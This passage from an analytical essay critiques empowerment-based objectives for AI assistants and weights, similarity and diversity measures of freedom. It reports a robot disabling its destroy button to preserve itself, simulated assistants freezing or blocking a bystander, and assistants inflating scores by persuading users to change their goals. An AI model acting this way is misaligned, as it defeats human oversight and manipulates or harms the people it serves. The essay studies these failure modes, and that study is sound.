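$$\sum_{r=1}^{N}\gamma_r^{\,N-r}\,\frac{1}{2\gamma^{2r}}+\frac{\gamma_r^{\,N}}{1-\gamma_r}$$

The first part covers the wait and the second covers everything after it. Each step of waiting costs about half as much as a step after the choice, until the wait becomes so long that the prospect of getting A or B is worth little. With the person's discount factor at 0.99, the best promise depends on the assistant's patience:

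| Assistant's discount factor ($\gamma_r$) | Steps before it obeys |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 30 |

Heitzig and Potham are right that the assistant would not refuse forever, but it might take 30 steps to do something it could do in one. With eight permanent alternatives instead of two, the best delay at $\gamma_r=0.99$ is 81 steps. If a step is a month, that is almost seven years. Unless the assistant's promise to act is binding, the same calculation will favour promising to act after another wait when the time is up.

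This result depends on counting the person's life after the choice. If the model ends when the assistant obeys, as it does in Proposition 8, there are no further penalties, and a patient assistant would rather finish quickly. So an assistant's willingness to act could depend on where the designer stops the simulation.

The table also shows a problem with tuning the discount factor $\gamma_r$. An assistant with $\gamma_r=0$ obeys at once, and one with $\gamma_r=0.5$ isn't too slow. But only an assistant that looks years ahead can tell careers from wall colours by where they lead. With monthly steps, an assistant with $\gamma_r=0.5$ would give almost no weight to anything after a three-year course. A discount factor high enough to protect her career also makes the assistant slow to let her begin it.

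The same reasoning applies to options that affect the assistant itself. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either one. Each working button adds a bit to the person's power, but pressing one also takes away the robot's help. They find that for most settings, the robot keeps the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because destruction would take away its help for good. It leaves the destroy button working only if it estimates that the person is very unlikely to press it. When the robot disables the button, the empowerment score rises even if the person has lost an option they value.

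### When someone else pays

An assistant can also raise one person's score by taking options from another. Yang and colleagues built simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid to measure this. Each is a five-by-five grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant that serves only the user. The two people head for their own goals, and each time one arrives, a new goal appears at random.

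They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. In each layout they trained one assistant to raise the user's effective empowerment and another to help with the user's inferred goal. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level under an assistant that acted at random. The figures give the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

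| What the assistant can do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained on user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The range of 27% to 96% that Yang and colleagues report therefore covers two objectives. The empowerment assistant did better in all four rows, although the differences in the first two could be chance. The largest gap is in the last row, where the assistant could stop the bystander from moving for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes her to stop it. The empowerment assistant already assumes she will move at random when it calculates the user's future, so it has less reason to freeze her.

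Under the paper's definition, any fall in the bystander's empowerment, however small, counts as disempowerment. If the reported rates apply that definition as written, an assistant that helped bystanders about as often as it harmed them could produce a figure near 50%. Such an even split can't explain the 96% rate, and the 27% rate may even mean that most bystanders did no worse with the empowerment assistant than with a random one.

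The random assistant is also an unusual baseline. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant learns to leave the box there because moving it does nothing for the user. An assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes free the bystander by accident, so she counts as worse off with the trained assistant. She would not if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

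Other cases involve more direct interference. In one, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stayed on the goal for the rest of the game while the bystander kept trying to reach it. This happened with the empowerment objective but not with goal inference, presumably because an assistant with a definite goal to serve had less reason to end up there.

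The measure captures little of what the bystander lost in this case. To estimate a person's empowerment, Yang and colleagues fix her first move, have everyone move at random until three steps have passed, and record her position. They then calculate how much information her first move gives about where she ends up. This calculation treats her goal like any other cell, so an assistant that parks on it lowers her score no more than if it parked on an equally accessible cell she has no use for. Her measured empowerment might even rise if the assistant blocked her goal and cleared a box elsewhere.

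Yang and colleagues recorded how often both people reached their goals, so Disempower-Grid is better suited to searching for hollow options than most of these experiments. Someone could search the layouts for cases where a person's empowerment went up and her reward went down. Such cases may be rare as long as new goals appear at random, for the same reason as in the block-moving task. Placing most of the goals in a few hard-to-reach cells would be a stricter test.

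Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, using 110 new layouts in which people had to collect a key before entering their goal. The ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached her goals more often and the user less often. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally, but they say the problem gives a designer no basis for deciding whose empowerment should count for more.

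## Weighting options by how much people care about them

Empowerment and goal-attainment power both count a career and a wall colour equally. A designer could instead give each goal $g$ a weight $w_g$, according to how likely the person is to want it or how much it would matter to her. Goal-attainment power then becomes

$$I_w(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} w_g\,C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

This formula is designed to violate the Neutrality axiom. Swapping the names of two goals now changes the score, because each weight stays with its goal.

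Suppose there is a 30% chance that the woman in the earlier example most wants to keep her job, and a 30% chance for each of her other two valued options. The chance is 1.8% for each minor option and 0.125% for each wall colour, so the sixteen weights add up to one. She makes no mistakes, and the assistant swaps the three valued options for the eight colours as before.

| | Weight of each | Before | After |
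|---|---|---|---|
| Three valued options | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Five minor options | 0.018 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Eight wall colours | 0.00125 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The sum falls by nine-tenths, or 3.31 bits. If every option had a weight of one-sixteenth, the sum would have risen from 0.50 to 0.81, or 0.70 bits, the same as the gain in empowerment.

The weighted score can show the loss even if the weights are quite wrong. Both menus contain the minor options, so the score falls whenever the three valued options together outweigh the eight colours. A designer therefore only needs to know that a valued option deserves more than about 2.7 times the weight of a colour.

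If the weights are shares of a fixed total, describing an outcome more finely also no longer raises the score. If the woman has a 1% chance of wanting new walls most, that chance is the same whether the goal set lists one colour or eight. If a designer instead gave every additional colour its own weight of 0.00125, the old problem would return, because 720 colours would make up for the three lost options in the score.

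### Menus for someone who may change her mind

Economists have a well-developed theory of this kind of weighting. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Someone who doesn't know what she will feel like on Friday may prefer a restaurant that serves both fish and steak to one that serves only one of them. If she already knew which she would want, a restaurant that served only that dish would be just as good.

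Kreps asked which rankings of menus make sense for such a person, and used two conditions. A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. And if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one brings none either. He proved that a complete and transitive ranking meets both conditions exactly when it could come from a formula of this kind:

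$$V(A)=\sum_{t} p(t)\,\max_{x\in A} u(x,t)$$

Here $t$ is a taste the person might turn out to have, $p(t)$ is its probability, and $u(x,t)$ is how good item $x$ would be for someone with that taste. The value of menu $A$ is the expected value of its best item.

An exact duplicate adds nothing to this value. Suppose a second nursing course opens that is identical to the first in every way the woman could care about. Whatever her taste turns out to be, the best item on the menu is as good as it was before, so no term in the sum changes. Under plain counting, the number of options would rise from eight to nine, adding 0.17 bits. An option also adds nothing if, whatever her taste, something else on the menu is better.

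The weighted sum for the woman is a special case of Kreps's formula in which an item is worth 1 if she wants it most and 0 otherwise. The general formula can also assign partial value to second-best options. If keeping her job would be 60% as good as nursing when she most wants nursing, losing the nursing course lowers the sum by $0.30\times0.4=0.12$, not 0.30.

Some theorists think this approach abandons freedom altogether. Suppes argues in *Maximizing Freedom of Decision* that someone who values a set of options only by its highest expected utility has given up the concept of freedom, and he regards Kreps's theory as close to that position. If the woman were certain to want nursing, Kreps's formula would value a menu with only nursing on it as highly as her full menu of eight. Her other options add value only if she might change her mind. Whether that is a fault depends on whether having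 alternatives matters to people who will never take them, as Sen thought it could.

The formula also needs real information about people's tastes. Foster describes Kenneth Arrow's 1995 proposal to measure freedom by this sort of expected value, and notes that it can reduce to counting options when every possible ranking of them is equally likely. Suppose an item scores 16 if it is the woman's favourite of the sixteen, 15 if it is her second favourite, and so on. If all rankings are equally likely, the best of her original eight options scores 15.1 on average and the best of the later thirteen scores 15.8. A designer who claims to know nothing about what people want would therefore still wrongly rate the later set higher.

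### What a reasonable person might choose

A designer who doesn't trust probabilities can use a cruder test. Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, judge a menu by the preferences a reasonable person in the chooser's position could have. An option counts if at least one such preference would lead someone to pick it. The test ignores the woman's actual tastes and how many people share a taste.

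In effect, each option's weight is now one or zero, but the result depends on the menu the reasonable person picks from. Romero-Medina (1998), in *More on Preference and Freedom*, describes two versions of the rule. In the first, an option counts if a reasonable person might pick it from the current menu. Suppose all reasonable people would take any of the woman's valued options over any minor one, and any minor option over any wall colour, but disagree about which option in each group is best. Before the swap, her three valued options count. After the swap those are gone, so reasonable people would pick among the five minor options. All five now count, and her freedom appears to have grown from three to five.

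The second version pools the two menus and counts only the options a reasonable person might pick from the pool. Only the three valued options qualify, so the comparison is correctly three to zero. But this works only while at least one of the menus still contains those options. Once both have lost them, an assistant can double her measured freedom by adding five more minor options.

Romero-Medina illustrates this with two prisoners. One can choose between beheading, hanging and the electric chair, and the other only between the last two. Under both versions the first prisoner has more freedom, although any reasonable person would rather live. Romero-Medina's own rule compares each menu with everything a reasonable person might pick if nothing were ruled out. Neither prisoner has any such option, so both score zero. The woman also scores zero after the swap, however many colours the assistant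 adds.

But the rule cannot distinguish between menus when all the best options are missing. Romero-Medina gives the example of a country without a free press, where people may still care which censored newspapers they can read. He suggests breaking ties by removing everyone's first choices and comparing the menus again, until they differ. An assistant could use a fixed reference list in the same way, but somebody would have to write the list and decide which preferences are reasonable.

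### Likely wants and important wants

The probability that a person wants something doesn't measure how much it matters to them, so the repair can fail. Suppose the woman's house has four lamps stuck off, and at any time she is equally likely to want each one on or off. Her goals now combine a life choice with a setting for every lamp, as in Heitzig and Potham's Composition Additivity axiom. Each stuck lamp halves the sum, because half of her combined goals require it to be on. Before the assistant acts, the sum is $0.99/16=0.062$.

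The assistant now removes her three valued options and installs four switches. The sum becomes 0.10, so her score rises by 0.69 bits. The weights were correct, but a combined goal counts as achieved only if every part of it is, so becoming a nurse with one lamp in the wrong state counts as complete failure.

Kreps's formula can avoid this if its utilities weight each part of a life by its importance and add the results. If the life choice is worth up to 1 and each lamp up to 0.01, the woman's menu is worth $0.99+0.02=1.01$ before the change and $0.10+0.04=0.14$ after it. But the designer has to give up the additivity of bits and estimate how much each part of her life matters. She may reveal her preferred lamp setting ten times a day, but she will choose a career only a few times in her life.

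### Where the weights come from

Heitzig and Potham suggest a version of this repair in their conclusion. They would replace the plain sum over goals with an expected value, using probabilities that the assistant updates as it learns about the person. They present this as a middle way between their own approach and *assistance games*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share an objective that only the person knows, so the machine has to learn it from her behaviour.

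How quickly the assistant learns determines where it falls between the two. Suppose the woman requests a nursing prospectus, and people who most want to be nurses are ten times as likely to do this as anyone else. By Bayes' rule, the weight on nursing rises from 0.30 to 0.81, and the weight on moving near her mother falls from 0.30 to 0.08. After a second sign of the same strength, the weights are 0.98 and 0.01. The assistant then has a strong reason to help with her application and almost no reason to preserve her option to move.

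Heitzig and Potham therefore also mention a rate of unlearning. If the assistant mixed 10% of the original weights back in every month, the weight on the move would be at least 0.03 after each mix. This would give some protection against a hasty conclusion about her, but whoever sets the rate decides how much a person's past behaviour should limit the options an assistant keeps open for her.

Learning weights brings back the need to infer what people want, which empowerment was supposed to avoid. One obstacle is that behaviour doesn't determine goals uniquely. In the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of the odds that someone picks one option over another is the rationality parameter $\beta$ times the difference in value. If she picks the first option 88% of the time, the product is about 2. We can't tell from her choices alone whether she is a careful chooser with a mild preference ($\beta=4$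 and a difference of 0.5) or a careless one with a strong preference ($\beta=1$ and a difference of 2).

Watching people choose between menus instead of single items would partly help. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended Kreps's theory so that a person's ranking of a richer set of menus reveals an essentially unique set of possible future preferences. But a taste with probability 0.30 and a stake of 1 adds as much to a menu's value as one with probability 0.15 and a stake of 2. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that earlier representations could not separate tastes from beliefs about them for this reason. He also considers how people's menu choices respond to information. The product of probability and stake is enough to score one person's menus, so this ambiguity is less serious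 than the one about $\beta$. The larger obstacle is that people seldom choose between menus in settings where their choices can be recorded.

Using population data could avoid much of this difficulty. Heitzig and Potham expect that language models already contain representations of common human goals, and that training such models mostly requires statistical data, so the assistant would not have to model any one person's goals. Surveys could also supply rough weights, which are enough for the wall-colour example.

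Weighting options this way disadvantages people with unusual aims. Suppose one of the woman's five minor options is singing in a choir, and the 1.8% figure comes from a survey. Among a million people with her menu, 18,000 would want the choir more than anything else on it. If the assistant closed the choir to one of them, the weighted sum would fall only from 0.99 to 0.972. With $\zeta=2$, the assistant would give up the choir to raise the chance of getting a nursing place from 90% to 94%. Plain counting would have protected the choir as much as nursing, and so would Pattanaik and Xu's rule, as long as a reasonable person might put singing first.

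### When the assistant changes the weights

So far, the woman's wants have stayed fixed while her options changed. Suppose the assistant removes the three valued options and then persuades her to care about paint. If the whole 0.90 of weight moves to the colours, they contribute 0.91 and the minor options still add 0.09. The weighted sum rises to 1.00, slightly above the 0.99 she had with all three valued options in place.

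The assistant can raise its score through persuasion even if it removes no options. Suppose she has a 50% chance of getting into nursing and can certainly have any paint she likes. With $\zeta=2$, nursing has a weight of 0.30 and contributes $0.30\times0.5^2=0.075$. If her enthusiasm moves from nursing to paint, the same weight contributes $0.30\times1^2=0.30$. More generally, moving a unit of weight from goal $g$ to goal $g'$ changes the sum by $C_{g'}^{\zeta}-C_g^{\zeta}$, so the score rewards steering people towards whatever is easiest to provide.

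Whether an assistant would act on this depends on how it treats changes in the weights. If it believes that she has one fixed set of goals, and it updates its beliefs correctly, it can't expect to raise the sum just by gathering evidence, because its future weights, averaged over everything it might observe, equal its present ones. It can benefit from learning only by using what it learns to help her better. It would also discount a sudden request for blue paint if it knew that it had put the idea into her head.

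This protection disappears if the assistant's model allows her goals to change and its score for each future moment uses the goals she will have then. The assistant can then also raise its score by persuading her to change her goals. The protection also disappears when developers train an assistant by trial and error on weights estimated from behaviour, because such training reinforces whatever raises the estimate, even if the assistant has no explicit plan to change what she wants.

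In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) make a broader version of this argument. They think systems built to satisfy human intentions will tend to change those intentions, because that becomes the simplest way to satisfy them. In their simulations, an AI that can affect people's values changes them drastically even when its influence is ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulations use simple environments and invented people, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real assistants.

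Small influences matter because they can accumulate. If each weekly conversation moved 1% of the woman's remaining interest in her three valued options to paint, and nothing pushed the other way, she would lose 41% of her original interest in them in a year and 93% in five years. In practice, something would probably push the other way, such as a phone call from her mother.

### Becoming free by wanting less

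Philosophers have long argued about the same move, usually under the name *adaptive preferences*, meaning wants that shrink to fit what is available. Isaiah Berlin's lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) at first described freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants. He withdrew that description when he reprinted the lecture in *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), because it implied that someone could become freer by getting rid of desires and that a tyrant could liberate his subjects by conditioning them to be content. Berlin concluded that a person's freedom depends on which options are open to her, whether or not she wants to take them.

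Philip Pettit (2011), in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference*, restates Berlin's argument with a prisoner. If freedom only required that nobody block the option a person prefers, a prisoner could free himself by coming to prefer prison. Pettit then goes further than Berlin, arguing that if adapting to the locked door doesn't make the prisoner free, neither does charming the warder into leaving it open, because the warder could still lock it. On Pettit's view, a person is free only if nobody else has the power to close her options at will.

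The first half of this argument applies to the weighted score. The woman who has learned to love magnolia walls has no more careers open to her than the day before, yet her score has risen from 0.10 to 1.00. The second half applies to every score considered so far, because her chances of reaching her goals depend on how the assistant behaves. Even with perfect weights, the score would give full credit for a nursing course that is available only because the assistant currently chooses to leave it open.

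In a footnote to the lecture, Berlin says that the extent of someone's freedom depends on how many possibilities are open to her, how important they are in her plan of life, and how society values them. He thought any such assessment could only be impressionistic. His objection is therefore to treating contentment as a substitute for having options, and he would still need something like weights, not just a count, to say that losing one option is worse than losing another.

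People also change their minds for good reasons. The woman might spend a day on a hospital ward and realise that nursing isn't for her, and an assistant that refused to accept this would be unhelpful. Foster distinguishes restricting someone's options from distorting her preferences, using the example of Jill, a graduate who feels pressure to adopt a local chieftain's preferences. He treats both as faults in the process of choosing, and his measures of opportunity leave them out. He notes in a footnote that Jill's preferences could come from nature, her mother or Jill herself without changing the measure. A weighted score has the same gap, so it would be the same whether the woman lost interest in nursing after a day on the ward or after a month of persuasion.

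### How persuasive current systems are

This worry matters in practice because AI systems are good at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The humans included ordinary people, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and practise for hours, and were offered £1,000 bonuses.

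In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate to Save the Children. This matters because people can report a new opinion to please an experimenter, but a donation costs them money.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to how quickly it can produce large amounts of information. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human speed and message length. An assistant in ordinary use has no such limits, so this result is consistent with their conclusion that training people "does not appear to close that gap" (quoted by Clark, 2026, in the newsletter *Import AI 462*).

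Under this explanation, the problem is harder to regulate, because good advisers also change people's minds by supplying information. A ban on lies or threats would leave much of the effect in place. An assistant could accurately tell the woman a great deal about the long hours and low pay in nursing, but very little about why nurses stay.

The experiments don't show that AI can rearrange a person's life goals. Giving to a charity or shifting on a political question is a much smaller change than giving up a career, and developers would not normally tell an assistant to win an argument with its user. The research on politics is especially extensive. In a March 2026 talk, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, Hackenburg described experiments with over 100,000 participants and hundreds of political issues. People might be harder to persuade about careers and family, because they know more about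 their own lives than about most policies. But many people discuss such decisions with an assistant when they are still unsure, which is when persuasion should be easiest.

A weighted score could also go wrong without any deep change in what people want. If a designer estimates the weights from people's choices, influencing those choices is enough to distort the weights. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots tried to persuade readers to choose sponsored books. An assistant that learned from those readers' choices would infer that people strongly prefer sponsored books.

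### Fixing the weights, or asking people to reflect

The most direct reply is to fix the weights before the assistant starts work. Persuading the woman to love paint then leaves the score at 0.10. Fixed weights also give the assistant no reason to resist when she changes her mind on her own, because the score counts what she could attain under each goal, whichever goal she has. But the assistant will keep protecting options she has lost interest in, and if she comes to want the choir most, its weight will still be 0.018.

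A designer could let the weights follow the user's own changes of mind and ignore those that the assistant caused. This requires estimating what the user would have wanted without the assistant, and there may be no good evidence of that for someone who has talked to it every day for years. Mitelut and colleagues propose hard-coded limits on how far an AI may influence values. A limit on each conversation would not be enough if small effects accumulate. The limit would have to apply to the total, which again requires knowing how much of the change the assistant caused.

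An assistant could use both sets of weights more cautiously by applying Foster's *effective freedom* ranking. One menu ranks at least as high as another only if its best item is at least as good as the other's under every preference the person might have. If those preferences include the woman's tastes from before and after the persuasion, her original menu is better by her earlier tastes and the new menu is better by her later ones, so neither ranks above the other. The assistant then can't claim an improvement, but it also can't claim one when she has changed her mind freely and wants help giving up an old option for a new one.

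Others would count only goals that a person endorses on reflection. This would rule out some manipulation, since people who understand how an assistant influenced them may reject the goals it led them to adopt. But few readers in that bookshop experiment gave up their book after learning which books were sponsored. They may have sincerely preferred it by then, or reconsidering may not have been worth the trouble.

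Reflection may also fail to produce an answer. The economist Robert Sugden argues that considered preferences fail as a standard of value when people lack stable and coherent ones. He proposes relying instead on people's considered judgements about opportunity. That may be a better account of what people are owed, but it doesn't give an assistant the ranking of options that the weights were supposed to provide. And if the woman reflects in conversation with the assistant, her endorsement is not independent evidence.

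A designer could get more independent evidence by surveying people who have never used the assistant and basing the weights on their goals, which the assistant could not have influenced directly. Repeating the survey every few years would allow for changes in society. But these weights would be for the whole population, so singing in the choir would still get a weight of 0.018, even for the 18,000 people who most want to do it.

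## Counting only options that differ from one another

Weighting options requires information about what people want. Another repair requires only information about how similar the options are, so that eight shades of paint count as little more than one option. Pattanaik and Xu already had this in mind when they called their counting rule naive. Van Hees (2004) retells their example in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*. Someone who can travel only by train and someone who can travel only in a blue car both have no freedom of choice. If each also gets a red car, the independence axiom implies that they are still equally free, although the first can now choose between train and car and the second only between colours of car. Foster blamed anonymity for the counting rule, but Pattanaik and Xu suspected independence, because it ignores how much a new option differs from the existing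 ones.

### Sorting options into groups

Pattanaik and Xu proposed a remedy in 2000. Someone first decides which pairs of options are similar. The rule then divides a menu into the fewest possible groups, where all the options in each group are similar to each other, and counts the groups. After the assistant has swapped the woman's three valued options for eight wall colours, the colours form one group and her five minor options form five more. Six groups make 2.58 bits, down from the 3.00 bits she had before. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, give a set of axioms that only this rule satisfies.

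A yes-or-no judgement of similarity ignores how much options differ. Van Hees objects that, if both pairs count as dissimilar, a blue train and a red bus would offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine. Options can also differ gradually. Each shade on a paint chart looks like the next, but the chart may run from white to navy, so the number of groups depends on where someone draws the line.

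### An effective number of options

Ecologists have a finer measure. A meadow with ten very different plants seems more diverse than one with ten species of grass, as Leinster and Meckes (2015) observe in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*. Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold had proposed a formula in 2012 that reflects this. Applied to a menu, it needs a similarity $Z_{ij}$ for each pair of options, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), and the share $p_i$ of occasions on which the person picks option $i$:

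$${}^{q}D^{Z}(p)=\Big(\sum_i p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\Big)^{1/(1-q)},\qquad (Zp)_i=\sum_j Z_{ij}\,p_j$$

The quantity $(Zp)_i$ is the average similarity between option $i$ and a randomly drawn pick. Leinster and Meckes call it the option's ordinariness. The formula divides 1 by the average ordinariness of the picks, and $q$ sets the kind of average, with lower values giving more importance to rare picks. If a person picks equally often among $n$ options that have nothing in common, the result is $n$, so one can read it as an effective number of options. Similarity can only lower this number. (*Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which applies the formula to the output of image generators, has this the wrong way round.)

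The designer still has to choose the shares $p$. As with channel capacity, they can take the maximum value over all possible shares. Leinster and Meckes prove that a single set of shares gives the maximum for every $q$, and that the maximum is the same for every $q$, so the designer doesn't have to choose $q$ either. In a deterministic world where no two options are alike, the logarithm of this maximum is ordinary empowerment.

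Suppose that the eight wall colours are 0.95 similar to each other and have nothing in common with the woman's other options. Together they count as

$$\frac{8}{1+7\times0.95}\approx1.05$$

options. Her five minor options, if they are also unlike each other, count as one each. The total is 6.05, or 2.60 bits. Her original eight options still give 3.00 bits, so the swap now lowers her score. Adding more colours would not help the assistant, because options that are 0.95 similar can never count as more than $1/0.95=1.053$ options, however many there are.

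If the formula assumed that she picks every option equally often, instead of using the maximum, then with $q=2$ adding the eight colours to her original eight options would cut the effective number from 8 to 3.7, because half her picks would be paint. The assistant would then have a reason to keep paint away from her. The maximum rises from 8 to 9.05, as it should when she gains options without losing any.

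The formula also weakens the light-switch trick. Suppose two homes that differ in one switch are 0.95 similar, two that differ in two switches are $0.95^2$ similar, and so on. Each switch then multiplies the effective number by $2/1.95$, which adds 0.037 bits instead of a whole bit. A phone with twenty on-off settings falls from 20 bits to 0.73. The trick still works with enough switches. It takes 83 to match a free choice among eight careers, which is a lot for a house but not for software.

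Computing the maximum can be slow because the general method goes through every subset of the options. Leinster and Meckes give strong evidence that no method is fast in all cases. A laptop took a few seconds for 25 options. The computation is much easier for some kinds of similarity table.

### Adding up what each option brings

Economists have mostly started from the distances between options. *Diversity*, a handbook chapter by Nehring and Puppe, describes a measure that Martin Weitzman proposed in 1992. Each new option adds its distance from the nearest option already on the menu. If distance is one minus similarity, the colours are 0.05 apart and all other pairs are 1 apart. If the first option is worth 1, the woman's original menu is worth 8. After the swap, the five minor options and the first colour are worth 6, and the other seven colours add 0.05 each, for a total of 6.35.

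This also detects the swap, but less reliably than the effective number does. Every further colour adds another 0.05, however many there are already, so 41 of them, fewer than most paint shops stock, would bring her score back to 8.

The total can also depend on the order in which one adds the options. For example, the options might be holidays of one, two and three weeks, with the distance between two holidays equal to their difference in weeks. Starting from the one-week holiday, adding the two-week holiday and then the three-week holiday brings 1 each time, for a total of 2. Adding the three-week holiday first brings 2, and the two-week holiday then brings 1, for a total of 3. The order makes no difference only if, among any three options, the two largest distances are equal. That is true of the paint example and of evolutionary trees, but not of holidays. Bossert and colleagues settle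 the order by working backwards. They remove the option that is closest to the rest of the menu, note its distance, and repeat. For the holidays this gives $1+2=3$. Their procedure agrees with a more general formula of Weitzman's. According to Nehring and Puppe, that formula has the odd property that an option can add more to a large menu than to a smaller one.

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, start instead from the attributes that options have. Each attribute $A$ has a weight $\lambda_A$, and the value of a menu $S$ is the total weight of the attributes found on it:

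$$v(S)=\sum_{A\,\cap\,S\neq\emptyset}\lambda_A$$

Here $A$ also stands for the set of options that have the attribute. Whales and rhinos are both mammals, so a list with both animals counts "mammal" once. In the woman's case, "changes the walls" might have a weight of 0.95 and each particular shade a weight of 0.05. Eight colours are then worth $0.95+8\times0.05=1.35$, and the total after the swap is 6.35 again. The totals agree because these attributes nest inside one another, as biological classes do, and Nehring and Puppe prove that Weitzman's simple rule is right exactly when attributes nest.

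When attributes overlap in other ways, comparing options in pairs may not be enough. Suppose each of three options has two attributes of weight 1. If all three share one attribute and each has another to itself, the menu has four attributes and is worth 4. If instead each pair shares an attribute that the third option lacks, the menu has three attributes and is worth 3. Any two options share exactly one attribute in both cases, so both menus have the same table of pairwise similarities.

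The woman might well have a menu of the second kind. A nursing course in her own town and one near her mother lead to the same profession. The second course and a transfer in her present job would both bring her near her mother. The first course and the transfer might both spare her a loan. Working with attributes would handle these overlaps, but thirteen options have 8,191 possible attributes, compared with 78 pairs.

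### Distances that contradict each other

Van Hees tried to repair the axioms of Pattanaik and Xu directly. In his version of independence, how much freedom a new option adds depends on how far it is from the menu it joins. If two menus offer equal freedom and the same option joins both, the menu that was further from it now offers more freedom. If one menu already offers more freedom, it still does after the addition, as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other menu.

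The condition needs a distance between an option and a whole menu, and the obvious choice is the distance to the nearest option. That leads to a contradiction, which holidays of one to four weeks can illustrate:

1. A menu with only the one-week holiday and a menu with only the four-week holiday offer equal freedom.
2. Add three weeks to both. Three is further from one than from four, so {1, 3} beats {3, 4}.
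3. Add two weeks to both. Two is one week from the nearest option on each menu, so {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}.
4. Now start again and add two weeks first. By the same reasoning {2, 4} beats {1, 2}, and after adding three weeks {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 2, 3}.

Measuring to the furthest option fails in a similar way. So does a mixture of nearest and furthest, under a slightly stronger condition.

Adding up the distances between all pairs of options gives a consistent ranking, but it rewards near-duplicates. The woman's eight original options have 28 pairs and a total distance of 28. After the swap, the total is 51.4, because every shade of paint is far from each of the five minor options. The swap therefore scores even better than it did under plain counting. Van Hees makes the same complaint and tries limiting how much a near-duplicate can contribute, but he proves that the limit conflicts with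 his other conditions.

These results do not rule out the effective number. It uses the whole table of similarities rather than reducing each new option to a single distance from the menu. Because it is a single number, it always ranks menus consistently. The next table compares the measures on four menus. The last three keep the first menu's five minor options but replace its valued ones with eight colours, fifty colours, or eight trivial options that have nothing in common.

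| Measure | Original menu | Eight colours | Fifty colours | Eight unlike trivial options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 8 | 13 | 55 | 13 |
| Sum of all distances | 28 | 51.4 | 321 | 78 |
| Groups of similar options | 8 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Weitzman's simple rule | 8 | 6.35 | 8.45 | 13 |
| Effective number | 8 | 6.05 | 6.05 | 13 |

### Trivial options that are unlike each other

The last column shows the serious problem. The assistant can offer the woman a ringtone, a font, a lamp, a brand of tea and four other unlike, trivial things, which brings her back to thirteen options and 3.70 bits. The relabelling argument still applies to any score that uses only similarities, because eight unlike trivial options have the same table of similarities as eight unlike careers and so must get the same score.

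A designer could make the swap lower her score by rating the eight options as partly similar to each other, as a ringtone and a font might be. A similarity above about 0.24 would be enough, and at one third no number of such options could make up for the three she lost. But it is hard to name anything a ringtone and a brand of tea have in common that nursing and moving house do not, except that the first two matter little. A designer who rates them as similar for that reason is weighting options by importance.

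Nehring and Puppe's model at least makes the weighting explicit, since the designer can give the ringtone's attributes small weights and the nursing course's large ones. Their formula is then a special case of Kreps's, in which each attribute stands for a taste that any option with that attribute would satisfy. It needs the same information about what people care about.

Bossert and colleagues treat diversity as only one consideration in judging a set of options, and say that a ranking by diversity is not a ranking by desirability. Some philosophers doubt that diversity measures freedom. Van Hees notes that Ian Carter argued in 1999 against the view that the diversity of people's options affects how free they are. Carter (2004) distinguished freedom from freedom of choice, partly to resolve disputes about whether similarity between options matters. For a designer worried about hollow options,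 whether the score is called a measure of freedom matters less than whether it falls when a person loses something she values.

### Important options that look alike

Discounting similar options can also hide a serious loss. Two versions of a bill may share 99% of their text and differ only in a clause that decides whether tenants can be evicted. At a similarity of 0.99, the two versions count as 1.005 options, so an assistant that removed one from a legislator's menu would lower the score by only 0.007 bits.

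The woman could lose nursing in the same way. Suppose two courses have the same campus, fees and timetable, but only one of them qualifies her to register as a nurse. If their similarity is 0.95, the assistant can drop the qualifying course and its score will fall by less than 0.04 bits.

People with a settled ambition are especially at risk, because the options they care about tend to be similar. If the woman had already decided on nursing, her three valued options might be courses with a pairwise similarity of 0.9, which together count as 1.07 options. The assistant could remove all three and add a ringtone and a font, and the effective number would rise from 6.07 to 7, even though a plain count would fall.

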